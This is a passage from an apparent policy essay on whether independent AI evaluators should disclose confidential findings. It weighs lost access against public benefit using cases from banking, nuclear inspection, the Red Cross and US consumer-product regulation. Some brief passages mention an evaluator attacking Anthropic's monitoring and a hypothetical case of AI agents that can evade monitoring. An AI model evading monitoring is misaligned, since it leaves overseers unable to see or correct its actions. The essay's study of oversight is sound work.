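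Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report on a confidential basis by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that reads it in private. He is right that the reason Anthropic gave does not cover his second request. Members of Parliament do not train frontier models, so the information could help a competitor only if it got out. To refuse again, Anthropic would need to argue that it can't trust the committee to keep the report confidential, or that a British committee has no legitimate reason to see it.

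### What a legislature needs to be a confidential audience

Events in 2018 give some support to the first of those arguments. That November, another Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a small software company, Six4Three, had obtained in a lawsuit and that a Californian court had sealed. When Six4Three's founder visited London, the committee used Parliament's powers to make him hand them over, and in December it published about 250 pages. Many people thought the documents ought to be public, but a company lawyer deciding whether to send a trade secret to a Commons committee will remember that the committee can publish what it receives, even against a foreign court's order.

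The same episode shows the limits of the committee's power. Commons committees may send for "persons, papers and records", but in this case the power depended on the founder being in London. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined repeated invitations to appear that year and faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. Even within Britain, the Commons has not imprisoned anyone for defying it since the nineteenth century. Byrne's committee could try to order White to produce the METR report, but she may not have a copy, and both Anthropic and METR are based in California.

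The US Congress is much better placed because its committees can subpoena American companies, and wilfully ignoring a subpoena is a crime. A confidentiality agreement between METR and Anthropic would not be a defence. The difficulty is political, since a committee majority normally has to support the subpoena and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute anyone who defies it.

A committee's power to demand documents is of limited use if it has nowhere secure to keep them. The intelligence committees in both countries have secure rooms and staff with security clearance, and Britain's committee members are bound by the Official Secrets Act. A business committee usually has none of this. It could copy a simpler arrangement from December 2017, when the British government let members of Parliament into a supervised room, by appointment and without their phones, to read its analyses of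 how Brexit would affect different industries. Anthropic could offer Byrne's committee something similar in London and let members take notes but no copies.

The redacted evidence puzzled even the researchers, so the committee's eleven politicians are also unlikely to understand it without help after an afternoon in a reading room. The committee can appoint specialist advisers, but they would have to sign the same undertakings as the members and have no ties to Anthropic or its competitors, which rules out many qualified people in this field.

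The committee should also agree beforehand on how it might later publish what it learns. Otherwise, it becomes another group that knows the findings but can't disclose them. A version of section 8 would be fair to both sides. The committee would vote on which passages to release, the company would have five days to object with reasons, and the whole House would then decide. The company would have more protection than Facebook had, but it could not block disclosure just by delaying.

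Evaluators can prepare for this by signing contracts that allow them to give their complete reports in confidence to a named legislative committee, if the committee asks and meets a stated security standard. With such a contract, Byrne could have written to METR, and Anthropic would not have been alone in deciding whether Parliament saw criticism of it.

### Protection for the official who reports upward

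All these routes depend on an insider taking the first step. CAISI's testers are ordinary civil servants, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids their managers from punishing them for disclosing evidence of, among other things, illegality, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last category matters most for AI because it covers dangers even when no law has been broken.

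The protection depends on whom the official tells. The Act protects an official who takes classified information to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints, but not one who gives it to a journalist. It also covers disclosures to Congress, but classified information qualifies only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. The June order moved the cyber benchmarks to the NSA, so it may have made it riskier for a tester to take those results straight to Congress.

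Intelligence staff have a separate route under a 1998 law. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress received it only in late September, after the dispute had become public. Lawyers could likewise decide that a finding about a private company's AI model does not concern an intelligence activity.

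Official channels do not guarantee safety either. In 2002 several former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste in a surveillance programme. In 2007 FBI agents searched their homes while looking for the source of a newspaper story about a different programme. Prosecutors never charged them. Officials who suffer retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but it had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and a right that takes five years to enforce won't reassure many people who depend on their salaries.

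AISI's staff are in a similar position in Britain. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger to health or safety through the proper channels, but not if they commit a crime by doing so. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official who makes a damaging disclosure about security or intelligence can't argue in court that it was in the public interest, even if the disclosure was to a member of Parliament. In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent an MP documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, and the government made sure that the 1989 Act excluded the defence he had used.

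Before there is anything to report, a tester would be wise to ask the agency's lawyers in writing which inspectors and committees may receive classified findings about AI models, and who at each has the right clearance. When there is a finding, the tester should record it on an approved system, with the date and the names of those they told, and leave the documents where they are. Taking documents home gives an agency that dislikes the finding a lawful reason to prosecute the tester.

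## Estimating what disclosure would cost in lost access

An official who discloses a classified finding may go to prison, while an outside evaluator that discloses a confidential one is more likely to lose access to the next model. The evaluator would then miss any problems with that model, and perhaps nobody else would be able to find them. This worry is reasonable, but an evaluator that never tries to estimate the loss can use it to justify withholding any finding.

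The estimate should include only the access that disclosure would cause the evaluator to lose. If there is a 10% chance that the company will end the arrangement within a year anyway, and a 30% chance if the evaluator publishes, then publication adds 20 percentage points to the risk. The estimate should also reflect how useful the access is. If a company ignores private warnings and the evaluator never publishes, continued access keeps the evaluator well informed but does little for anyone else.

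### Four ways to lose access

A company can respond to disclosure by expelling the evaluator, telling it less, or replacing it with a friendlier one. Other companies may see what happened and refuse to give evaluators access at all. Most signs of lost access have a possible innocent explanation, which the evaluator should try to rule out.

| Loss | How it would show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
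| Expulsion | The company ends the agreement early or doesn't renew it | The assessment had reached its planned end |
| Less candour | Slower answers, more refusals, fewer problems that staff mention unprompted | Staff are busy with a release, or security has tightened for everyone |
| Other companies refuse | Negotiations stall, or new clients demand wider redaction rights | A change of management or an unrelated lawsuit |
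| Replacement | A new evaluator arrives soon after a critical report, with narrower questions | The new evaluator has skills the old one lacked |

Expulsion is the easiest loss of access to see, especially if the evaluator has the right to announce it. A loss of candour is much harder to detect, because the evaluator seldom knows what people would otherwise have told it. One place to look is the private version of a company's risk report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report with a franker estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR told the public how the two versions differed. Anthropic's lawyers might make the next private version as guarded as the public one. METR would still receive it on schedule and would have no refusal to object to.

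The best evidence on how the risk of being replaced affects auditors comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fear of replacement. METR takes no fees from AI companies, which removes part of the problem, but the companies still choose who examines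 them.

### Prescott's case for secrecy

The standard theoretical argument that publication makes inspection worse comes from Prescott's paper *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). He assumes that a bank knows its own condition, while the supervisor has to rely partly on the bank's reports, which cost money to check. Banks have a reason to mislead the supervisor even when nothing becomes public, so the supervisor needs to punish those it catches.

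Prescott and Slivinski (2009) point out in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* that a bank admitting a problem has to deal with its supervisor and, if the supervisor publishes, with the market's reaction too. A healthy bank has little to fear from this, but a weak bank may keep quiet, so the supervisor loses candour when it most needs it. They compare the supervisor to a police officer whose informants would stop talking if the officer named them.

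Suppose, for illustration, that admitting a problem costs a bank 1 in extra supervision, and that publication would cost it another 4 in lost business. A bank that lies and gets caught pays the same costs plus a penalty of 5. If the supervisor keeps the results secret, honesty costs 1 and getting caught costs 6, so honesty is the better choice when the chance of detection exceeds one in six. If the supervisor publishes the results, honesty costs 5 and getting caught costs 10, so the chance must exceed one in two. The supervisor must then make its checks three times as likely to catch a lie, or accept worse information.

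In general, a bank does better by being honest if the chance of detection is at least C/(C + F), where C is what it loses by admitting the problem and F is the added penalty if it is caught lying. Publication raises C, but this matters much less when F is large. If publication raises C from 1 to 5, the required chance rises from about 17% to 50% when F is 5, but only from about 1% to 5% when F is 95. If there is no penalty, a bank gains from lying unless detection is certain, whether or not the supervisor publishes.

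The argument therefore loses most of its force when the law compels both access and truthful answers. American bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to inspect it, and a banker who makes false entries to deceive them can go to prison for up to 30 years. But the law can't easily compel unprompted candour, because it can't punish a banker for failing to mention a vague worry that no examiner asked about.

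Prescott's analysis also leaves out any benefit from publication. Financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt make this objection in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024). They argue that if publication makes investors discipline weak banks, supervisors should raise the penalties for untruthful reporting and publish anyway. They add that examiners often delay a downgrade because they fear being wrong, and that publication would force them to justify the delay. METR couldn't raise penalties in this way because it can't fine anyone.

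Secrecy also has drawbacks, according to *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015). Prescott treats a supervisor's interventions as secret, but investors can usually see when a regulator makes a bank raise capital after a stress test. A bank that admits it is weak may therefore suffer even if the regulator publishes nothing. Berlin also assumes that the regulator can't impose very large penalties, so it has to let some weak banks off to get honest reports.

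In the simplest case, the regulator lets every bank it believes to be strong operate without extra capital. If it detects a fraction m of false reports, it must excuse at least a fraction 1 − m of the weak banks that confess. A regulator that detects 90% of false reports must therefore excuse at least one in ten of these banks, and at a detection rate of 30% this rises to seven in ten. Investors expect this leniency and charge banks more for uninsured loans. Berlin finds that publishing is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's methods are inaccurate, because secrecy then requires so much leniency.

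An AI evaluator that works by consent fits Prescott's assumptions better than a bank examiner does, because it relies on what the company shows it and has almost no power to punish a lie. If METR discovers that a company has lied to it, for example, it can only tell people. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue. By contrast, the EU AI Office can itself fine a company for giving it misleading information.

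Embedded assessment changes this calculation because evaluators can examine the evidence themselves. An engineer who feels betrayed by a report may stop talking, but an evaluator who still has access to the logs can see what the company's agents did. An evaluator that expects to publish criticism should therefore try to secure direct access to records and depend less on interviews. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. Evaluators would then find it easier to notice if the company became less candid.

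### Nuclear inspection in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its dealings with Iran are a useful test because some of its access there has been compulsory and some voluntary. Under an agreement in force since 1974, Iran must let inspectors into its declared nuclear facilities. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors broader access to information and places, but Iran has never ratified it and has applied it only provisionally.

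In February 2006 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's parliament had already passed a law to end voluntary cooperation if that happened, and within days Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors broader access. It did not resume until January 2016, under the nuclear deal with six major powers, though inspectors kept visiting declared facilities throughout. The agency clearly lost ten years of broader access because of the referral, but probably not because of publication alone. It had been publishing critical reports on Iran since 2003, and Iran kept applying the protocol until the vote made sanctions much more likely.

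Iran's next restrictions followed the sanctions themselves. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on the country. In March, after a second round of sanctions, Iran stopped giving the agency early notice of the designs of new facilities.

Iran suspended the protocol again in February 2021, although the board had not passed a new resolution against it. Its parliament had ordered the suspension two months earlier, soon after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, to press for relief from American sanctions. By November 2021 the IAEA had told its board that monitoring had suffered since February. The board censured Iran in June 2022 for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 surveillance cameras. Iran had already been withholding the cameras' recordings for more than a year,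 so inspectors lost only footage they had hoped to see later.

The effect of disclosure in 2025 is almost impossible to separate from the effect of war. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency itself stopped verification when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran did not pass a law suspending cooperation until July.

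Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. On 19 November, the head of the IAEA (2025) told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The board passed another resolution the following day, and within hours Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. The timing suggests that the resolution was the trigger, but relations were already poor. Iran International published an explanation linking the stalled access to the UN sanctions reimposed in late September. The agency still carried out some verification until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

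Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent three days at Iran's Bushehr power station in June 2026. In September, the United States and three European governments complained that inspectors had not entered any declared facility since that visit. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of November, inspectors had not had access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, but it no longer knows where that material is.

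Iran blames its attackers for the disruption to monitoring. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. Its ambassador to the agency said that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In September the four governments had cited the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from going in. Their statement, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), adds that the board had put off a mandatory step against Iran for more than a year to give it time to cooperate. The delay did not restore access either.

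The votes of 2006 and 2022 are the best evidence here that public censure reduces access, since Iran reacted within days both times. But Iran cut back cooperation that went beyond its basic safeguards agreement, and the inspections required by that agreement continued until the attacks. An AI evaluator has no compulsory minimum of access, so it could lose more. It should also estimate separately how much access it would lose by publishing and how much it would lose by going to a government that can punish the company. A company might tolerate a critical report but still cut off an evaluator whose findings had led officials to order a model offline, as the Commerce Department in effect did with an Anthropic model in June 2026.

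### The Red Cross's four conditions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits people detained in wars and other conflicts, and in practice it usually depends on the cooperation of whoever is holding them. It raises abuses with those authorities in private. ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) explains that confidentiality helps it to reach victims, now and in future, and allows candid talks without political posturing. But the promise of confidentiality depends on the authorities taking its recommendations seriously. The ICRC may publicly condemn specific violations only if all four of these conditions hold:

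1. The violations are major, and the party responsible has repeated them or is likely to.
2. ICRC delegates saw them, or have established their existence and extent from reliable, verifiable sources.
3. Private representations have failed to end them, and so have any attempts to enlist others who might have influence.
4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The fourth condition covers both immediate and long-term interests, so the organisation has to consider prisoners it may want to visit years later. The organisation also accepts a greater responsibility when it has witnessed especially serious events that the public doesn't know about. Embedded evaluators will often be in that position.

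Before condemning anyone, the ICRC can discreetly ask other governments to help. It can also announce that its private dialogue with a party is going badly, without describing the violations or its recommendations. It does this partly to stop people from mistaking its silence for approval. An AI evaluator could likewise announce that it has raised a serious concern and is dissatisfied with the company's response. This would reveal no secrets, and the evaluator would probably lose less access than if it published a full report.

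In October 2003 the ICRC publicly criticised the indefinite detention of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and its effect on their mental health. The United States let the ICRC's visits continue. In June 2007 the ICRC condemned Myanmar's military government for major and repeated abuses of detainees and civilians. It had little access left to lose, because it would not accept the government's conditions for prison visits and had been unable to make any for about a year and a half. The visits resumed in 2013. An AI evaluator likewise has the least access to lose when the company has already stopped cooperating, although the evaluator may then have little recent evidence to publish.

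The ICRC keeps its reports confidential and forbids governments to release any part of them. It has long reserved the right to publish the whole report if a government releases flattering extracts. AI evaluators could put the same term in their contracts, since companies like to quote good reviews. The ICRC also refuses to testify about specific violations in legal proceedings. An AI evaluator can't promise that, because a court or Congress could demand its files. A careful company will therefore hold some things back even if the evaluator publishes nothing, so publication may reduce its candour by less than Prescott's argument suggests.

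### The anti-torture committee's public statements

The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture inspects prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals. Countries that join its 1987 convention are legally required to let it in, even after it has written a critical report about them. The committee's reports are confidential unless the government agrees to publish them, as most now do.

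As an exception, Article 10(2) of the convention lets the committee make a public statement if a country fails to cooperate or refuses to improve matters in light of the committee's recommendations. The committee must first give the government a chance to state its views, and two-thirds of the committee's members must vote in favour. The committee cannot make a statement solely because conditions are very bad.

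By the end of 2024 the committee had made eleven such statements: four about Russia, two each about Turkey and Bulgaria, and one each about Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan. It had made more than 500 visits by then, or roughly 45 for every statement. It later returned to Turkey, Greece, Bulgaria and Belgium. Its first statement about Russia, in 2001, concerned Chechnya, and it continued to visit the country for years afterwards.

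Russia moved to leave the convention in 2025. By then the Council of Europe had expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia complained that it could no longer get a member elected to the committee. While Russia belonged to the council, shutting out the committee would have endangered a membership it valued for other reasons. An AI evaluator's access is safer if the company would also lose something else by ending it.

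The committee's experience is encouraging, but it mostly shows that access required by a treaty survives occasional criticism. It is weak evidence about candour, since outsiders can't tell whether prison staff became more guarded after a statement. The committee may also have held back when it expected a bad reaction. An AI evaluator could easily copy the voting rule. If two-thirds of its board had to approve any disclosure that the company opposed, one angry researcher could not end a useful relationship. The board would need to be able to vote within days, though, and none of its members should have ties to the company.

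### Voluntary safety reports in aviation

American aviation regulators have tried to protect candour that they can't compel. Airlines and their crews voluntarily report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and share data from flight recorders. Under 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA can designate a type of voluntarily provided information as protected if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that the information helps the FAA carry out its safety or security duties, and that withholding it is consistent with those duties. The FAA can then withhold the information even from people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

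The rule also says when the FAA may disclose protected information:

- in summaries that identify nobody, to explain why it needs to change a policy or regulation;
- to correct a condition that compromises safety or security, if that condition continues uncorrected;
- for a criminal investigation or prosecution;
- to pass on information about threats to civil aviation.

The exception for uncorrected conditions works much like a remediation deadline, but with no set date. An airline can report a fault knowing that the information will stay private if it fixes the fault. An AI evaluator could offer companies similar terms for problems they volunteer and keep more discretion over whether to publish those it finds itself, which would give companies a reason to report problems before the evaluator finds them.

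Who receives the reports also seems to matter. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for pilots to report hazards, but many pilots distrusted it because the same agency could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million.

Confidential reports can still go unused. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators reviewed voluntary safety reports and FAA data and found a long history of close calls between helicopters and airliners there, including 85 especially close ones in just over three years. The FAA already had this information but restricted helicopter traffic near the airport only after the crash. An evaluator that stays quiet to keep receiving information should therefore check that someone is acting on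 it.

### What a company would lose by expelling a tester

An AI company benefits in several ways from letting testers in, most obviously in its reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly announced their embedded evaluators, and an evaluator known to criticise its hosts gives them more credibility than one that never does.

The company also gets security work, often for free. For example, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, work a commercial security firm would have charged for. Expelling METR would not remove any remaining vulnerabilities, and a malicious attacker might find them.

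Government contracts are a weaker incentive for now. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to require AI companies bidding for contracts to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Under such rules, a company without a credible auditor could lose sales. At present, it would mostly lose goodwill in Washington, which is still valuable because officials have shown that they can force a model offline.

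Expelling an evaluator would also embarrass a company. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised publicly to admit outsiders, and Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea. Prescott's reasoning about voluntary disclosure suggests that if most leading companies accept testers, customers will wonder what the others are hiding. But this pressure works only if people notice a refusal, and they may not if a company just declines to renew a contract. Most of the risk of losing access therefore probably comes at renewal.

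The company will weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of keeping the evaluator. Charnock and his colleagues list staff time, the risk to trade secrets, and the fear that an embedded team will uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Because companies fear lawsuits, an evaluator is probably more likely to lose access for accusing a company of misleading the public than for reporting a weak safeguard, even if the safeguard matters more to safety.

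### Access after criticism so far

The evidence from 2026 offers mild reassurance that an oversight body can publish criticism and keep its access. METR published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring in March and of its risk report in May. Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access, and a standing METR team had started work by October. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face hack and then agreed to a further study. The companies had other reasons to open up, including political pressure and the hack itself, so criticism may have made them less willing than they would otherwise have been, but not enough to outweigh those reasons.

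Companies have also narrowed access during this period. Anthropic stopped METR's check on how it divided its computing power, and Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had limited its pilot. Neither decision followed a published finding from the same project. Both look more like ordinary reluctance to share sensitive information than punishment, although Apollo's complaint is too recent to judge. Even so, an evaluator can lose access without having criticised anyone.

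Technology companies have been harsher with critics who had no formal agreement. In August 2021 Facebook, now Meta, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. It said they had broken its data collection rules and cited its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission, whose officials publicly rejected that justification. Around the end of 2023, the image-generation company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film stills. Although neither case involved private access, both show that a technology company will sometimes accept bad publicity to get rid of a critic.

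None of the private evaluations described here ended with a company openly expelling its evaluator over published criticism, but this is weak evidence that it wouldn't happen. If each of METR's four critical publications on Anthropic in 2026 had carried a 25% risk of expulsion, METR would still have had about a 32% chance of keeping its access through all four. With a 50% risk, the chance would have been about 6%. Assuming METR did keep its access, the record makes a very high risk unlikely but is compatible with a substantial one.

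The cases are also not a representative sample. METR softened some of its criticism and never called the current risk high, and the public might never learn of a company that ended an arrangement after a harsh draft.

For a well-known evaluator that publishes a measured criticism within its agreed terms, a reasonable starting guess might be that publication adds five to fifteen percentage points to the chance of losing access within a year. The company is probably several times as likely to become less candid as it is to withdraw access. Both estimates are guesses, and they should be higher if the finding reveals commercial secrets, exposes the company to lawsuits or could lead a government to restrict a model. A newer evaluator with no public profile should also assume a higher risk, since the company could replace it without attracting much comment.

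The evaluator can improve on these guesses by logging each request for information, how long the company took to reply, whether it refused, and how many problems staff mentioned without being asked. If refusals double in the month after a critical report, while a comparable evaluator at the same company sees no change, the report is the likely cause. The log has to begin before the evaluator finds anything serious, or there will be no earlier period to compare with.

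## Estimating what a public warning would achieve

An evaluator that has estimated how much access it would lose by publishing also needs to estimate how much more harm would occur if it kept its findings confidential. If the company is going to repair a safeguard next week anyway, a public warning today prevents at most a week's harm. AI evaluators have issued too few warnings to learn much from their own record. But regulators of consumer products, workplaces and drugs have published many findings about named companies, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

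### Who could act on a warning

A public warning can reduce harm in four ways: users protect themselves, the company fixes the problem sooner, other companies look for the same problem, and lawmakers change the rules.

Among users, businesses could do the most with an AI warning. If a bank learns that its supplier's agents can evade monitoring, it can stop those agents from moving money or change supplier. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can do little except stop relying on it. Many of the worst dangers fall on people who have never used the model, such as hospital patients when criminals use it to attack their hospital. The patients can't protect themselves, but the hospital's engineers can patch its systems if they learn from the warning what kind of attack to expect.

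A company may fix a problem sooner after a public warning because delay starts to harm its business. Customers ask questions, investors worry, and staff who are hard to replace may object to working on something they now think is unsafe. A public warning adds most where a private one has already failed. If the engineers are already working as fast as they can, publicity may only distract them.

Other companies may have the same weakness without knowing it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a warning could reach all the relevant engineers in a day. Some could test their own systems that week if they knew roughly what to test for.

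Lawmakers can require actions that a public warning can only encourage, but a new statute usually takes years. Requests for information can be faster. For example, Liam Byrne's committee took only weeks to ask Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report.

### How section 6(b) works

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods from cots to power tools. It often learns of a danger from the manufacturer, because companies must report products that may be hazardous. Section 6(b) of the law it enforces then restricts what it may publish if the public could readily work out who made the product. According to the text in CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2019), the procedure has these steps:

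1. **Notice.** The commission sends the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days before publishing it.
2. **Objection.** The manufacturer can comment, and can ask the commission to publish its comments alongside the information.
3. **Checks.** The commission must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that publishing it is fair in the circumstances, and that doing so serves the purposes of the law.
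4. **Second notice.** If the manufacturer says a document is inaccurate and the commission still intends to publish it, the commission must give at least five days' notice of the date.
5. **Court.** Before that date, the manufacturer can ask a federal court to block publication, which the court may do if the commission neglected its checks. The commission can ask for a fast hearing, and the court must then rule within 30 days.
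6. **Urgent danger.** The commission can shorten either notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it.

The rules are stricter for hazard reports that companies file themselves. The commission must keep these secret unless it has issued a formal complaint, accepted a written settlement, obtained the company's consent or made the urgent-danger finding. These restrictions don't apply if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule. The commission also can't withhold the information from congressional committees.

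In 2008, Congress cut the first notice period from 30 days to 15. CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023) also cites a 1980 Supreme Court ruling that the restrictions cover requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist can't get around them by requesting the files.

Parts of the procedure would suit AI evaluators. A company that can publish its reply next to the criticism has less reason to dispute every sentence. The commission must also retract any inaccurate or misleading disclosure in a manner equivalent to the original, which few critics promise to do. The extra protection for companies' own reports encourages candour, but it may also put the tightest limits on what the commission can say about the dangers it knows best.

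### The Fisher-Price sleeper

In October 2009 Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the toy company Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held a baby at an angle of 30 degrees. Paediatricians advised that babies should sleep flat on their backs. The company eventually sold 4.7 million of the sleepers.

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) reconstructs what happened next from internal documents and interviews. Fisher-Price learned of a death in 2012. In February 2018 it told CPSC that it knew of 14 but denied that the product had caused any of them. CPSC's staff counted 17 the same day, and one of them wrote that when the commissioners saw the figures "they are going to flip".

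The public heard little of this. In May 2018 CPSC announced that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged parents to use the straps, but it named neither Fisher-Price nor the Rock 'n Play. Parents could easily have concluded that a strapped-in baby was safe. CPSC's officials rejected a statistical analysis in which Fisher-Price's consultants found the sleeper less risky than a cot, but did not think they had enough evidence of their own. They commissioned a $248,000 study from Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, and Fisher-Price kept selling the sleeper in the meantime.

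In early 2019 CPSC sent the magazine *Consumer Reports* data on injuries and deaths, but forgot to remove the names of products and manufacturers. It asked the magazine to destroy the data. The magazine refused, and linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play.

On 1 April the magazine asked CPSC for comment. The same day, CPSC told Fisher-Price that it would issue a public warning and gave the company 24 hours to respond, using the exception for urgent danger. On 4 April Fisher-Price offered a recall, though at first it wanted to send owners only a new warning label. CPSC published its warning on 5 April, citing ten deaths since 2015. A full recall followed on 12 April, and by then the official count was more than 30 deaths.

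The committee's Democratic majority staff concluded that the sleeper might still have been on sale without the accidental release. CPSC's head of compliance told them that the agency had responded to a combination of early results from Mannen's study, further reports of deaths, and the release. The timing supports the staff's view, since CPSC acted on the day it learned of the article, and the documents show no earlier plan for a recall.

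The staff put most of the blame for the silence on section 6(b). They quote a former acting head of the federal road safety agency, who called it "a dangerous anomaly among federal safety agencies". But the exception for urgent danger was available throughout 2018, and CPSC used it within a day of learning that the story would come out anyway. The law discouraged a warning by demanding accuracy and letting the company sue, but it didn't forbid one. An AI evaluator could have the same trouble with an emergency clause in its contract if nobody has decided what counts as an emergency. It could agree on a trigger in advance, such as a second independent report of the same failure.

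The effects spread beyond Fisher-Price. Kids II recalled its inclined sleepers on 26 April 2019, after *Consumer Reports* had linked them to deaths too, and Dorel recalled its own on 31 July, although it said it knew of no deaths. Consumer Reports' *While They Were Sleeping* recounts that by December large retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, had promised to stop selling all such sleepers, including those that had not been recalled. The magazine eventually linked inclined sleepers to at least 73 deaths, and Congress banned them in May 2022. Fisher-Price therefore acted within days of learning that the facts would come out, its competitors within weeks or months, and Congress after three years.

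### The Peloton treadmill

In the Peloton case, CPSC warned the public deliberately. On 18 March 2021 Peloton disclosed that a child had died in an accident involving its Tread+ treadmill, but it resisted a recall. On 17 April CPSC told households with children to stop using the machine immediately. It said it knew of 39 incidents, including the death, in which the treadmill had injured or trapped someone or something, and it released a video of a child being pulled under one.

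Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading", according to Axios' *U.S. regulator warns against Peloton treadmill after child death* (2021). On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, Peloton agreed to a recall, offered full refunds and stopped selling the treadmill. Its chief executive apologised for having resisted.

By then the count had risen to more than 70 incidents, according to the recall announcement (CPSC, 2021). Some owners may have recognised their own accidents in the warning and reported them, which would be a further benefit of going public. But by early March 2021 Peloton had already received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machine, according to a settlement it reached in January 2023. It agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, partly for telling the regulator too late.

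Few AI findings would be as easy to act on as the Tread+ warning. Parents knew whether they owned the treadmill and whether they had small children, the video made the danger obvious, and unplugging the machine removed the danger. Peloton also had a lot to lose because it sold an expensive product under a well-known name. An AI company has a reputation to protect too, but a video can't show a monitor failing to detect something.

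Both cases are also famous because the warnings worked. An evaluator that estimated its chances from Peloton and Fisher-Price alone would be too optimistic.

### Warnings without the company's agreement up to 2026

CPSC now issues many more warnings of this kind. It issued 38 in 2023 and 63 in 2024 after companies refused a recall, according to Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025). In *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, Mays (2026) counted 422 recalls that year and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. That implies about 119 warnings, nearly twice as many as in 2024. LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) puts the increase since 2021 at more than 700%.

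In January 2026 the agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, presented the record number as proof that CPSC doesn't operate under a "gag rule" and needs no change in the law to warn people. CPSC published his statement in a list of his achievements (CPSC, 2026). The figures support him on the narrow point that a determined regulator can issue warnings under section 6(b).

Many recent CPSC warnings concern obscure online sellers, so they are less useful for judging how easily the agency can name a large company that has lawyers. In March 2026, for example, CPSC warned people about full-face snorkel masks that could make it hard to breathe. Amazon customers had bought about 84,000 of them, and the Chinese seller had not responded (Product Safety Letter, 2026). That month's warnings also covered candles whose remote controls had coin batteries that a child could reach. CPSC doesn't have to follow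 the notice procedure when a product like that appears to break a safety rule.

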